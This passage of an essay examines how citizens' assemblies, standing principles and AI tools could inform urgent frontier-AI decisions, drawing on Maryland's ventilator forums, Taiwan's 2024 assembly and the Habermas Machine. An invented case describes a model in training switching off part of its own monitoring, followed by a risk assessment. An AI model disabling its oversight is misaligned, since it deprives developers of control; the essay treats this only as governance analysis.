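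How long they have depends on T. Taken literally, the dates in *AI 2027* left about ten months as of December 2026, enough for one six-month process but not two in a row. But a scenario describes only one possible path, and other forecasts allow more time. Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at all work that can be done remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community predicted in February 2025 that the first general AI system would arrive in mid-2030. That would leave time for seven consecutive six-month processes from December 2026. Crunch time could begin earlier, because AI may automate AI research before it masters everything else.

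Many people expect much slower change. Cotra says that mainstream economists tend to expect slightly better technology by 2050, with change at about the pace of the past 25 years. In that case T is decades long or crunch time never comes, and countries could hold assemblies, see how they turned out and hold them again. The premise that windows are short would then be true only of incidents and commercial decisions.

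These forecasts are harder to use because people mean different things by "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Cotra took part in a 2024 panel where about seven of ten speakers expected AGI by 2030, defined as AI that can do everything humans can. Eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she asked about the apparent conflict, people switched to a weaker definition of AGI. A forecast date is little help in estimating T unless the forecaster also says what AI will be able to do by then.

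People who cannot decide between these forecasts still have a reason to start early. A process held now costs money and may need repeating if crunch time is far off, but one that begins later may be useless if crunch time is near. The argument is strongest for questions that will be much the same whenever AI arrives, such as who should have a vote on such a committee, and weaker for questions that depend on technical details nobody knows yet.

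### Which deadlines were real

A statement that there is no time to consult anyone is a kind of emergency claim, which political theorists such as Jennifer Rubenstein examine as a political act. A person who calls something an emergency wants others to put it ahead of competing problems, and often to accept shortcuts. The claim may be true and still benefit the person who makes it. It is therefore worth asking whether the company could have undone each decision in 2026, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and what set the deadline.

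Most of the decisions were at least partly reversible. OpenAI ended both of its pauses. It released Astra with limits on advanced cyber work and planned to widen access later, but could also have narrowed it. However, nobody can undo a successful attack carried out with a released model. A company that uses a new model to design the next one cannot easily discard what it has learned, and it cannot undo the theft of a model. Anthropic delayed its training partly to protect its next model from theft, so in that case waiting reduced the risk of an irreversible loss.

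The cases differ more in how foreseeable they were. Nobody could have predicted the date or target of the July breach. But OpenAI had first published its framework for dangerous capabilities in December 2023, more than two and a half years before Astra. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having High cyber capability, one level below Critical. A 19-week jury that began at the end of February would have reported in mid-July, before the tests of Astra in August. Its members could have considered who should have access to such a model and what safety evidence a company should publish before releasing it, although they could not have judged whether Astra was at the Critical level.

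Commercial competition set some of the deadlines. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. None of this proves that either company rushed, and OpenAI had recently held back a model even though doing so put it at some disadvantage. Competitive deadlines bind a company that acts alone, but unlike physical deadlines, they could be relaxed by governments, which could require all companies under their authority to wait. Foreign competitors would still be a problem, since Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

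Companies also gain from being the ones who say how much time there is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software commentator's blog, points out that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November date and cannot check when training begins. Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October, and the essay a month later presented it as evidence of responsibility. The blogger believes that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. A company with the same control could also claim that a decision could not wait, and outsiders would be unable to check that either.

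Urgency can be a reason to slow AI development rather than let insiders decide quickly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible because he thinks making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown. An opponent could reply that a pause would serve people who already wanted to stop AI, so this claim of urgency needs checking too.

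A practical check is to ask what would have happened if the company had waited another six weeks. If staff ignored a security alert for that long, an AI agent might continue an attack. If OpenAI had waited with Astra, it would have lost revenue and perhaps part of its lead, and defenders would have gone without a tool that might have helped them. These losses are real, but people can weigh them against the value of a public hearing. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks in November and used the time mainly for security and alignment. It continued to sell its existing models during the delay.

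## Deliberating in advance on standing principles

A citizens' jury that takes 19 weeks cannot advise on a decision due in ten days unless it starts about four months before the decision arises. Nobody will know exactly what the choice is that early, but the jury's members can settle some of the questions it will depend on, such as how much risk is worth taking and who should bear it. They can then write their conclusions as standing principles for the people who will decide.

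### How the method works

The method has seven steps.

1. Organisers list the dilemmas that decision-makers can expect. For AI, recent incidents supply many of them, such as whether to continue training a model that has misbehaved.
2. They separate the questions of value from the technical ones and take the questions of value to the public.
3. A citizens' assembly or jury deliberates on those questions as usual.
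4. The members write principles, state when each one applies and rank them in case they conflict.
5. The authority gives the principles to named people who will have to apply them.
6. Those people practise on invented cases and report any principle they cannot apply, so that the members can rewrite it.
7. The same assembly, or a new one, revises the principles on a fixed date and after each use.

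A simple test helps with the second step. If people would still disagree after accepting the same facts, they disagree about values. Engineers can investigate whether a model can hide its actions from its developers, but they have no special authority on how much risk of this the public should accept in exchange for benefits such as faster medical research.

Specialists and officials still handle the emergency, within the limits the principles set. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is a precedent for the citizens' role. Its members started from a long-term emissions target and proposed policies to reach it, while weighing who should bear the burden.

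### Scarry's argument for preparation

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry gave a lecture titled *Thinking in an Emergency* in 1994 and published a book with the same title in 2011. She objects to governments that claim an emergency leaves no time for ordinary deliberation and ask people to set normal procedures aside. In an interview excerpted as *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, she says that "thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible".

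She argues that people should think beforehand and practise the result until they can act on it quickly. The political theorist Bonnie Honig summarises her examples in *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (2014). When somebody's heart stops, bystanders who have learned resuscitation begin it at once, without looking for an expert. Communities in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan have contracts to help one another in floods, fires and droughts, and hold exercises every year. The contracts specify who brings which tool, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and nobody a rope.

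Scarry also thinks that plans made without the public are impractical. The United States built nuclear shelters for its leaders but not for the population, and planned to give important officials special passes. But if the president's car is stuck in traffic, other drivers have to move aside, and nobody has asked them to agree to this or trained them to do it. Switzerland, by contrast, committed to shelters for all its inhabitants.

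These examples are good evidence for practised procedures, but they differ from AI emergencies in two ways. First, everyone agrees that a bystander should try to restart a stopped heart, so the training does not have to settle a dispute about values. Second, heart attacks and floods are familiar. Honig contrasts them with the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, which was unprecedented, so nobody had practised for it, and which the US government met with indifference. Activists demanded that researchers suspend the normal rules for clinical trials because patients were dying while they waited. The established procedure was part of the problem, and a society that had practised it more might have been slower to change it.

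Scarry's defenders could reply that principles can prepare people for surprises better than drills can. For example, long before anyone had heard of AIDS, citizens could have considered whether dying patients may take drugs that researchers have not finished testing. This reply works only if the public can reach usable conclusions on a painful question while it is still hypothetical.

### Maryland's ventilator forums

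In a severe influenza pandemic, a hospital may have more patients who need a ventilator to breathe than it has ventilators. Staff then have to choose quickly who gets one, and the patients they pass over will probably die. A team led by the physician Lee Daugherty Biddison of Johns Hopkins University asked people in Maryland in advance how staff should choose. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) gives much the same reason as Scarry for deliberating in advance, which is that in-depth deliberation would not be feasible during the crisis.

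*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 half-day forums held between May 2012 and May 2014. Most of the 324 participants were members of the public, and the rest worked in health care or disaster response. The two groups attended separate forums so that the professionals' expertise would not sway the others. Participants received background material in advance and talked in groups of five to nine with a trained facilitator. They discussed who should get a ventilator when there are too few, and whether staff should ever take one from a patient who needs it to survive and give it to another. They also questioned a panel of experts, whom the organizers had told to give facts, not opinions.

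About half of the people who answered the second question both before and after the discussion changed their minds. Half a day was long enough to change opinions, although this does not prove the new opinions were better. By the end, 58% of the public and 79% of the professionals thought staff should sometimes move a ventilator from one patient to another.

For the first question, participants considered six principles and said how often each should guide the choice. The table shows their answers after discussion and what the team did with each principle in its 2017 framework.

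| Principle | Often or always | Never or rarely | Use in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 71% | 8% | Main part of the score |
| Likely to live longest after recovery | 56% | 16% | Second part of the score |
| Most valuable to others in the pandemic | 48% | 21% | Left out |
| Has lived through the fewest stages of life | 30% | 28% | Breaks ties |
| First come, first served | 21% | 48% | May break remaining ties |
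| Lottery | 4% | 82% | Preferred way to break remaining ties |

The framework turns these principles into a points score. A patient receives one to four points according to a standard measure of organ failure, which predicts short-term survival, and three more if another illness will probably cause death within a year. Patients with the fewest points come first. For example, a 45-year-old with very severe organ failure has four points. A 74-year-old with much milder organ failure and terminal cancer also has four, one for the organ failure and three for the cancer. Age breaks the tie, so the 45-year-old comes first.

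Some details that look purely medical are judgments about fairness. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues left mild and moderate long-term illnesses out of the score because poor people and people of colour are more likely to have several of them, often through worse access to care. An expert who treated this choice as a technical matter might have added to an injustice without noticing. Somebody therefore has to look for value judgments within the technical work too.

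Under the framework, a triage officer who is not the patient's own doctor applies the score with a small team, within 90 minutes if possible. Hospitals keep a list of approved officers and should train them with drills. Patients can appeal only when the officer wants to take away a ventilator, and they can dispute only how the officer applied the rules. The public's unease about removing ventilators was one reason for allowing this appeal, so the forums changed the design. On most other points, participants agreed with existing expert guidance, and experts working alone might have written something similar.

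The team could not afford random selection, so it recruited through advertisements and local organisations, and 63% of the lay participants for whom it had data held a degree. Who took part matters because groups differed in what they wanted. After adjusting for other characteristics, Biddison and colleagues found that Black participants had about a third of white participants' odds of often or always wanting to save the most years of life, and were more likely to favour first come, first served. In *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (2020), Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues found that people in Central Texas more readily brought up family as a central consideration. One region's principles may not suit another, which is a greater problem for AI companies because their models have users almost everywhere.

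### What happened in the pandemic

COVID-19 reached Maryland less than three years after the team finished its framework. Five health systems, together representing more than half of the state's hospitals, built their own plan on the results of the forums. *Operational recommendations for scarce resource allocation in a public health crisis* (Ehmann, Zink and colleagues, 2020) describes how the health systems kept the emphasis on survival but removed age as a tie-breaker. Lawyers, the governor's office and federal civil rights officials had warned that using age this way might be discriminatory.

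By September 2020 none of the hospitals in the group had needed to use the plan. The Maryland framework was meant to become compulsory only if the governor declared an emergency and ordered hospitals to follow it. A later version, the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), is still subtitled "Recommended Framework for Maryland", so the state had apparently not made it a standing requirement ten years after the first forum.

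Maryland is therefore good evidence that public deliberation can reach decision-makers before a crisis begins, but not that they will follow the principles under pressure, because nobody had to. Even with a framework in place, the hospitals' working group met remotely once or twice a day for its first six weeks. Principles that still need six weeks of legal and practical work would miss a two-week window, so that work has to come before the crisis too.

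Other US states were often less prepared. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) searched more widely, for state plans for care in a disaster, and found 31. Twenty-one of these included continuing work with the public and health-care providers, but only 16 had clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility, so consulting the public did not ensure that a state had settled who would act on the result, or when.

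### Public input to AI companies' principles

AI companies have also asked the public for principles, though mainly for how their models should behave. An early example was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans. A "constitution" here is a written set of principles that a company uses to train a model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the participants were a roughly representative group who proposed and evaluated principles. Anthropic removed duplicates and made small wording changes, then trained a research model on the result. It later used one clause to train a model that it released.

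The effect was small, but the public's words did reach a product. The exercise was weaker as deliberation, because people can propose and rate statements without hearing anyone else's reasons.

In the same year, OpenAI ran a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants, and changed parts that people disagreed with. This gave the public a more direct way to influence the company's rules, but OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on.

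In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore criticises the company because a small internal team wrote the document, with input from Claude and a few outside experts but not from Claude's tens of millions of users. She wants Anthropic to open the next revision to those users. Expert drafting is not necessarily a fault. Experts also wrote the Maryland framework, but they first listened to 324 people and could say where they departed from what they heard. Anthropic's own exercise in 2023 makes it harder to argue that asking the public was impractical.

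Even with better public input, these documents would not guide every decision an AI company makes. A principle about how a chatbot should discuss politics does not help executives decide whether to restart a training run. For that, the public would have to deliberate on principles for the company itself.

### A hypothetical ten-day decision

The following case is invented. In the spring, a citizens' assembly spends several weekends on the risks of training advanced AI, and a laboratory agrees to follow the three principles that its members write:

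- Training may continue only if the chance that it leads to a loss of control over the model is below 1 in 10,000.
- Three assessors from outside the company estimate this chance, and all three must put it below the limit.
- The prospect of falling behind a competitor does not justify an exception.

In the autumn, staff discover that a model in training has switched off part of its own monitoring during a test, and they pause the training. The laboratory has ten days to decide whether to continue. After that, another project will take over the computers, and getting them back would take two months.

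The assessors study the logs for a week. They estimate the chance of losing control at 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. The last figure is above the limit, so training may not continue. The executives do not have to decide how much danger the public should tolerate, and they cannot use a rival's progress as an excuse to continue.

The second principle determines the outcome here. Training could have continued under the middle estimate, 1 in 20,000, but not under the average of the three, about 1 in 5,300. If the assembly had specified only the limit, the laboratory could have chosen whichever method gave the answer it wanted. Requiring all three assessors to agree was a judgment about values rather than statistics. The members accepted that the laboratory would sometimes stop without good reason, because they thought continuing when it should have stopped was worse.

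Nobody can tell from the principles whether the model was evading its monitors or had made a harmless error, or whether a repair would bring the third estimate below the limit. The principles also leave open who appoints the assessors, so a company could look for three optimists. More fundamentally, nobody can check a figure such as 1 in 10,000 against experience, because there is no record of many similar training runs. Applying the limit therefore depends on the assessors' judgment rather than on a measurement reaching a given level. The assembly also might never have considered the harm that stopping could cause if the laboratory needed the unfinished model to defend hospitals against an attack already under way.

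### How standing principles fail

The hospital case illustrates the first problem, that people cannot foresee every situation. The Maryland forums dealt only with ventilators in an influenza pandemic. In 2020 the hospitals also had to plan for shortages of blood, intensive care beds and treatment for kidney failure. Ehmann and colleagues found that the aim of helping patients survive carried over but the procedure did not. Doctors can give a patient a week on a ventilator and then reconsider, but they cannot recover blood after a transfusion.

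An assembly can prepare for such gaps by ranking its general aims and adding a default rule, such as that officials should prefer an option they can reverse. But a default ignores differences between cases, and sometimes no option is reversible. Officials could also ask an AI system to apply the public's values to the new case, although somebody would have to check its answer.

Vague wording causes problems even in situations that people foresaw. Almost half of Maryland's participants thought that a patient's value to others should often or always count. In discussion, some of them meant usefulness during the pandemic, while others meant the skills a society would need to rebuild afterwards. The hospitals later considered giving health-care workers extra points when allocating intensive care. They rejected the idea partly because they could not decide who qualified, and partly because they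 feared that people would see it as discrimination and lose trust.

Testing the wording on cases can reveal this kind of problem early. Ehmann and colleagues asked 11 doctors to judge which of 20 imaginary patients would live at least another 12 months. The doctors' agreement scored 0.957 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An assembly on AI could test a phrase such as "adequate human oversight" by giving ten engineers 20 invented incidents and counting how often they reached the same answer. They would probably agree less than the doctors did, since medicine has much more experience of predicting survival. If so, the members would at least know before the assembly ended that the phrase needed more work.

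Principles can also become outdated. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) reports that New York issued draft guidelines on ventilators in 2007 and revised them in 2015, partly to reflect the public's values. Waiting eight years to revise principles would be far too long for AI. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could be binding for two years, or until a model passes a set benchmark. The second condition suits AI better, because a sudden advance may change the question long before two years pass.

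Somebody may also have to adjust the rules during a crisis, when no assembly can meet. In Maryland a committee of officials and clinicians could change the scoring, but only to help more patients survive and only based on objective data. This lets experts correct a technical mistake without reopening the choice of values. An AI company could similarly let its safety staff replace a test that no longer works, but not change the level of acceptable risk.

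Selective reading may be the most serious of these failures, because people in charge can ignore a principle while claiming to follow it. The Maryland experts show how much latitude even people acting in good faith have in interpreting principles. They left out value to others, which many participants supported, and preferred to break ties by lottery, the least popular option. Both decisions can be defended. A person who thinks lotteries should rarely decide may still accept one between two patients who are otherwise equal. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues also argue that public opinion cannot by itself determine what is ethical. But an executive with money at stake could use the same argument to discard whatever was inconvenient.

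The public can limit dishonest readings of a principle if the assembly records its reasons as well as its conclusions, so that outsiders can tell when an interpretation defeats the principle's purpose. A company could be required to publish a written explanation each time it applies or departs from a principle, and the assembly's members could meet afterwards to judge it. These measures don't stop a bad decision at the time, but they discourage dishonest readings if the company cares about its reputation.

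### How much authority to hand over

A principle can be clear, recent and honestly interpreted and still have no force. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale of democracy levels, Maryland's forums were at level 1, because the experts decided what to do with the results. The public therefore had little formal power over the people who wrote the framework, even though it would have been mandatory for every hospital once the governor gave the order. An AI company that promises to follow its own constitution strictly may likewise have given the public no control over the text.

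Anthropic could easily have given its 2023 exercise more authority. Ovadya and colleagues point out that it might have reached level 2 if the company had set rules in advance for how it would edit the proposals and on what grounds it could reject them. It would have reached level 3 if Anthropic had made a binding commitment to adopt the result.

The invented laboratory faces the same choice. If the assembly's principles are at level 1, the executives can read them on the ninth day and restart the training anyway. At level 2, the board would need to use its agreed veto procedure to override them, such as a two-thirds vote with published reasons, which it could do within ten days. Level 3 protects the principles from commercial pressure, but the laboratory could not override a mistake by the assembly. An expiry date or a narrow scope would limit the damage. For example, the laboratory might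 accept level 3 for the decision to restart after a serious incident and level 1 for everything else.

A company also needs a way to keep its promise. Meta, for example, treats its Oversight Board's decisions on individual Facebook posts as binding, although the board is not representative of the public and can only advise on wider policy. Landemore hopes that a global constitution for AI would gain force the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Governments and campaigners invoke the declaration, and those who break it damage their reputations, even though no court enforces it. She expects this to take decades, which would be too slow if crunch time comes soon.

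Maryland law protects health-care providers from civil and criminal liability if they act in good faith under the governor's emergency proclamation. A doctor who moved a ventilator according to the framework would therefore not have to fear prosecution. Legislators could similarly protect AI executives from shareholder lawsuits for stopping a training run when a public principle required it. This protection would remove one reason to continue the run, though it would not require anyone to stop.

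## Using AI to speed up deliberation among people

Standing principles give little help with a choice that nobody foresaw. People have to deliberate after the choice arises, and the process has to be shorter than usual. Deliberation can be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and others helped rewrite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and doctors praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

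AI can already do some of the staff's work in a public deliberation far faster than people can, but it is less clear how much sooner the whole deliberation would end.

### Tasks that AI can take over

An AI interviewer starts with a fixed list of questions and adapts its follow-up questions to each answer. Other software then sorts the transcripts by theme. A model can hold thousands of these conversations at once. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports 80,508 interviews in 70 languages, held during one week in December 2025. If a human interviewer could do 40 a week, Anthropic would have needed about 2,000 of them to finish in the same time.

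AI can translate speech or text almost immediately. The European citizens' panels use human interpreters, who keep up with the conversation, so AI would not make their sessions shorter. It could save organisers the time they spend booking interpreters and translating the information kit. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, in *Position* (2026), argue that AI should support deliberation and count translation among its main uses, but give no figure for the time it saves.

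Software can also group opinions. On Polis, an open-source platform, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The program groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that several groups support. It does this while people are still voting, whereas staff would have to read and sort everything first. But participants cannot reply directly to one another's arguments.

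Language models can read long submissions and list their themes. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. Weinberg, in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), says that a city government could not have handled so many before. This claim is about capacity and does not show how much time the city saved.

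In small groups, software can keep time, set the order of speakers and prompt people who have said little. The British think tank Demos tried this with 41 randomly selected residents of Camden, in London, who discussed adult social care over three online sessions. Trained facilitators led some discussions. In others, participants ran the conversation themselves and the software prompted anyone who stayed silent. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to contribute without a facilitator. But some groups sat in silence at first, and several people found even 10 to 15 minutes too long.

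Automated moderation lets 400 people meet as soon as 40 could, because organisers do not have to find and train dozens of facilitators. It does not make any single group finish earlier, and the silences in Camden suggest that some groups used their time less well.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues do directly compare speed for another task, drafting a statement that a divided group can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system of language models to do this, named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published their experiment in 2024. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the system works as follows.

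1. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph with an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model combines the paragraphs into many candidate statements, for example 32, with different wordings and compromises.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements. Members then rank these themselves.
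5. Members write critiques of the winning statement. The system uses them to produce revised candidates, runs the simulated election again, and the members rank the new statements.
6. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole sequence takes about 15 minutes per question.

The predicted rankings can identify a statement that majorities prefer to each alternative, even if few people put it first. Suppose statement A would lower the voting age to 16, B would lower it only for local elections, and C would keep it at 18. The second model predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. A simple vote would produce a tie between A and C, since only one person puts B first. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins when the system compares the statements in pairs. When the researchers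 tested the system with different parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. They also approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers got similar results with a demographically representative sample of people in the UK.

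The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. If a mediator takes five minutes per draft, 12 drafts take an hour, so the AI saves little time in a process that lasts months. The greater advantage is that one system can draft for hundreds of groups at once.

Later papers have questioned whether the participants deliberated at all. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that participants never argue with one another and only respond to statements that the machine has calculated they will find acceptable. This description of the experiment is largely right, although participants do see condensed versions of other people's reasons and can criticise the result. A rise in agreement doesn't show whether people changed position because somebody else had a good reason or because the machine wrote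 a smooth compromise.

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that finds agreement among statements people wrote, such as Polis, and AI that writes the agreement itself, such as the Habermas Machine. They think the second kind risks replacing deliberation.

Both objections are weaker if the members have already argued face to face. Tessler and colleagues leave the job of running the discussion to people or other systems, so the machine need not replace face-to-face argument. Citizens' assemblies often run out of time when writing their recommendations. A system that offered several wordings within a minute would help most at that stage, and the members could still reject all of them.

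Whoever sets up the system also has to make a political choice about how much weight to give minority opinions. In the experiment, the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. Organisers can change the rule for combining rankings to favour minorities more or less. An assembly could choose that rule itself before it starts, because afterwards everyone would know which side a change would help.

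### Collecting opinions quickly

Anthropic's interviews took one week, but according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, the company published the results about three months later, in March 2026. Claude sorted the answers, and a small team of researchers then analysed them. The interviews therefore took up a small part of the time from invitation to result, although Anthropic had no decision waiting on the results and may not have hurried.

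The interviews drew out more than a poll would have. Many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned time with their families only when the interviewer asked what they hoped to gain from productivity. But the interviewer asked about hopes and fears, and those answers are less useful to an executive than answers about a particular choice. Users also spoke only to the interviewer, so the interviews collected opinions without any deliberation among users.

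The same is true of Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, which ran for 30 days in October 2025. A month is enough for a company with policy staff, but it is short for a community group that has to meet before it can agree on a reply. AI can speed up the reading of submissions, but that doesn't give anyone more time to write them.

Engaged California, a platform run by the state's Office of Data and Innovation, may go further. It first gathered views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires and has since turned to the effects of AI on work and society. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels likens it to an online deliberation in which people talk to one another in real time with AI facilitators. The comparison holds to the extent that participants talk to one another in this way, rather than mostly sending in comments for software to summarise, which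 would be a consultation with better analysis.

### Taiwan's assembly and the laws that followed

Taiwan's online assembly of 2024 is the best-known case of fast deliberation followed by legislation. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later summed it up as "From broad listening to law in two months," though the actual timeline was more complicated.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Seven experts advise on the reading material |
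| By 8 March | Tang is urging the legislature to amend the law on electronic signatures |
| 23 March | 447 people deliberate online for an afternoon |
| 17 April | The ministry discusses the results with AI companies |
| May | The legislature amends the signature law, and the cabinet approves a fraud bill |
| 12 July | The legislature passes the fraud bill |
| 31 July | The fraud law takes effect |

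The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes the assembly. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. The organisers selected people from these to match the population by gender, age and region, and also recruited some digital professionals. The participants met in 44 groups on a Stanford University platform that managed speaking time and encouraged quieter members. They watched two short videos, discussed proposals for how large online platforms should use AI against false information, and questioned eight experts.

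*Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll in which 436 people stayed to the end and answered surveys before and after deliberating. They judged proposals the organisers had written and did not draft their own.

The assembly took place 46 days after the experts' meeting, so the later part of Taiwan's preparation and the event itself took about six and a half weeks, close to the six weeks that a fast citizens' jury would take without AI. The automated moderator made it easier to run 44 groups at once, but the process was no shorter.

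Tang's two months refer to the signature law, which makes it harder to impersonate people online. Work on that change began before the assembly, though the assembly may have added to its support. Two weeks before the assembly met, the Taipei Times (2024) quoted Tang hoping the amendment would pass quickly. Four days after the assembly, Tang told Stanford students that the amendment was in the legislature and that Tang believed all three parties supported it (archive.tw, 2024).

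The fraud law is more closely connected to the assembly. The Taipei Times reported the cabinet's approval of the bill in May. The bill passed on 12 July, 111 days after the assembly (Tseng and Yang, *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*), and took effect on 31 July (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024).

The ministry says the bill matches what the public wanted, for example by requiring advertisers to disclose deepfakes. But the participants had discussed platforms and AI in general rather than this bill, and the government may well have written the same rule without them. Tang says scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within 12 months of the law taking effect. If so, the law seems to have worked, but the drop doesn't show how much the assembly shaped the law.

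The case shows that a government can prepare a national deliberation in weeks and legislate on a related subject within months. Neither the ministry nor the legislature had to follow the participants' views, so the exercise was at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. Politicians' work after the deliberation took up most of the time between the experts' meeting and the fraud law.

### How much faster the whole process can be

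Suppose AI makes a share p of the elapsed time run s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. A process that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table uses illustrative shares rather than measurements.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Whole process if AI is 10 times faster | Whole process if AI is instant |
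|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| 0.6 | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |

If AI can speed up tasks that take 60% of a deliberation's time, the whole process can become at most 2.5 times faster, even if AI did those tasks instantly, because the other 40% of the time remains. To save more time, an organiser would have to use AI for more tasks or shorten the rest in some other way.

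The formula also assumes that the tasks come one after another. Suppose a jury takes 19 weeks, with 12 weeks of preparation and seven weeks of meetings. If AI cut the preparation to a tenth, the formula would give a total of 8.2 weeks. But organisers also recruit the members during those 12 weeks, and recruitment takes three to eight weeks however quickly the information kit is ready, so the jury would still need 10 to 15 weeks.

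Meeting on consecutive days would save another six weeks and requires no AI. If recruitment took three weeks, AI-assisted preparation happened during that time and the jury then met for four days in a row, it could report in under four weeks. To advise within a two-week decision window, it would have to start a little less than two weeks before the window opened, compared with four weeks for the fastest jury without AI.

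Like the six-week estimate, this one assumes the authority has already agreed to hold the jury. AI can do little to speed up that political agreement, the official response or any legislation that follows. People invited to the jury also need time to reply and arrange leave or child care.

Adopting new tools can also take time. Weinberg thinks most public institutions lack the staff to choose, test and supervise AI for deliberation, and so depend on vendors. A government that starts looking for a supplier when the decision window opens may use up the time it hoped to save.

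Organisers can also choose a tool that does not help. In 2023 a European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds gave its members goggles so they could meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who observed the panel, say the goggles made it harder for older and less technically experienced people to take part. The session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call.

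### Whether people can deliberate faster

The remaining steps include the deliberation itself, which Enríquez and colleagues think nobody should try to speed up. In their view, the work of understanding other people, updating beliefs and reaching an accommodation "cannot be compressed without sacrificing the preference transformation" that makes deliberation valuable. By preference transformation, they mean that people come to want something different after hearing and weighing reasons. They accept AI that makes information easier to find or sorts thousands of comments, but they object to using it to hurry the participants' own thinking.

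If they are right, a very short deliberation should change people's views little. But one afternoon of deliberation in Taiwan changed some views a great deal. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell by 27.5 percentage points, from about 83% to 56%. Maryland's half-day forums on ventilators also changed many minds, and even the 15-minute rounds with the Habermas Machine left groups less divided.

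Enríquez and colleagues support their claim with research by James Fishkin, who holds the trademark on deliberative polling. These polls take less than two days on average, so the evidence they cite for the value of slow thinking comes from quite short events.

These results refute the strongest form of the claim, but people can change their answers without careful thought. The Taiwanese participants may have changed theirs because they learned that disclosure would help people evade the algorithms, or because they noticed that an expert sounded doubtful. Their scores on a knowledge test rose by only about half a correct answer. The organisers compared the same people before and after the event, which does not show what changed their minds, and a survey at the end of an afternoon cannot show whether the change lasted. The ministry reports shifts of less than ten points for all the other policy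 proposals.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that each kind of task probably has a minimum time, which is longer for writing recommendations than for judging a prepared proposal. People writing rules for an AI company first need to discover where their aims conflict, and some conflicts appear only when somebody tries to write a compromise. An urgent choice about AI may be closer to judging a proposal, since a board deciding whether to restart, delay or abandon a training run already has a list of options.

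AI might also let people do some of the thinking earlier. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position but gave them no new information. Participants became less extreme, mainly because they got better at seeing other perspectives. Thousands of people could do this at home before a meeting.

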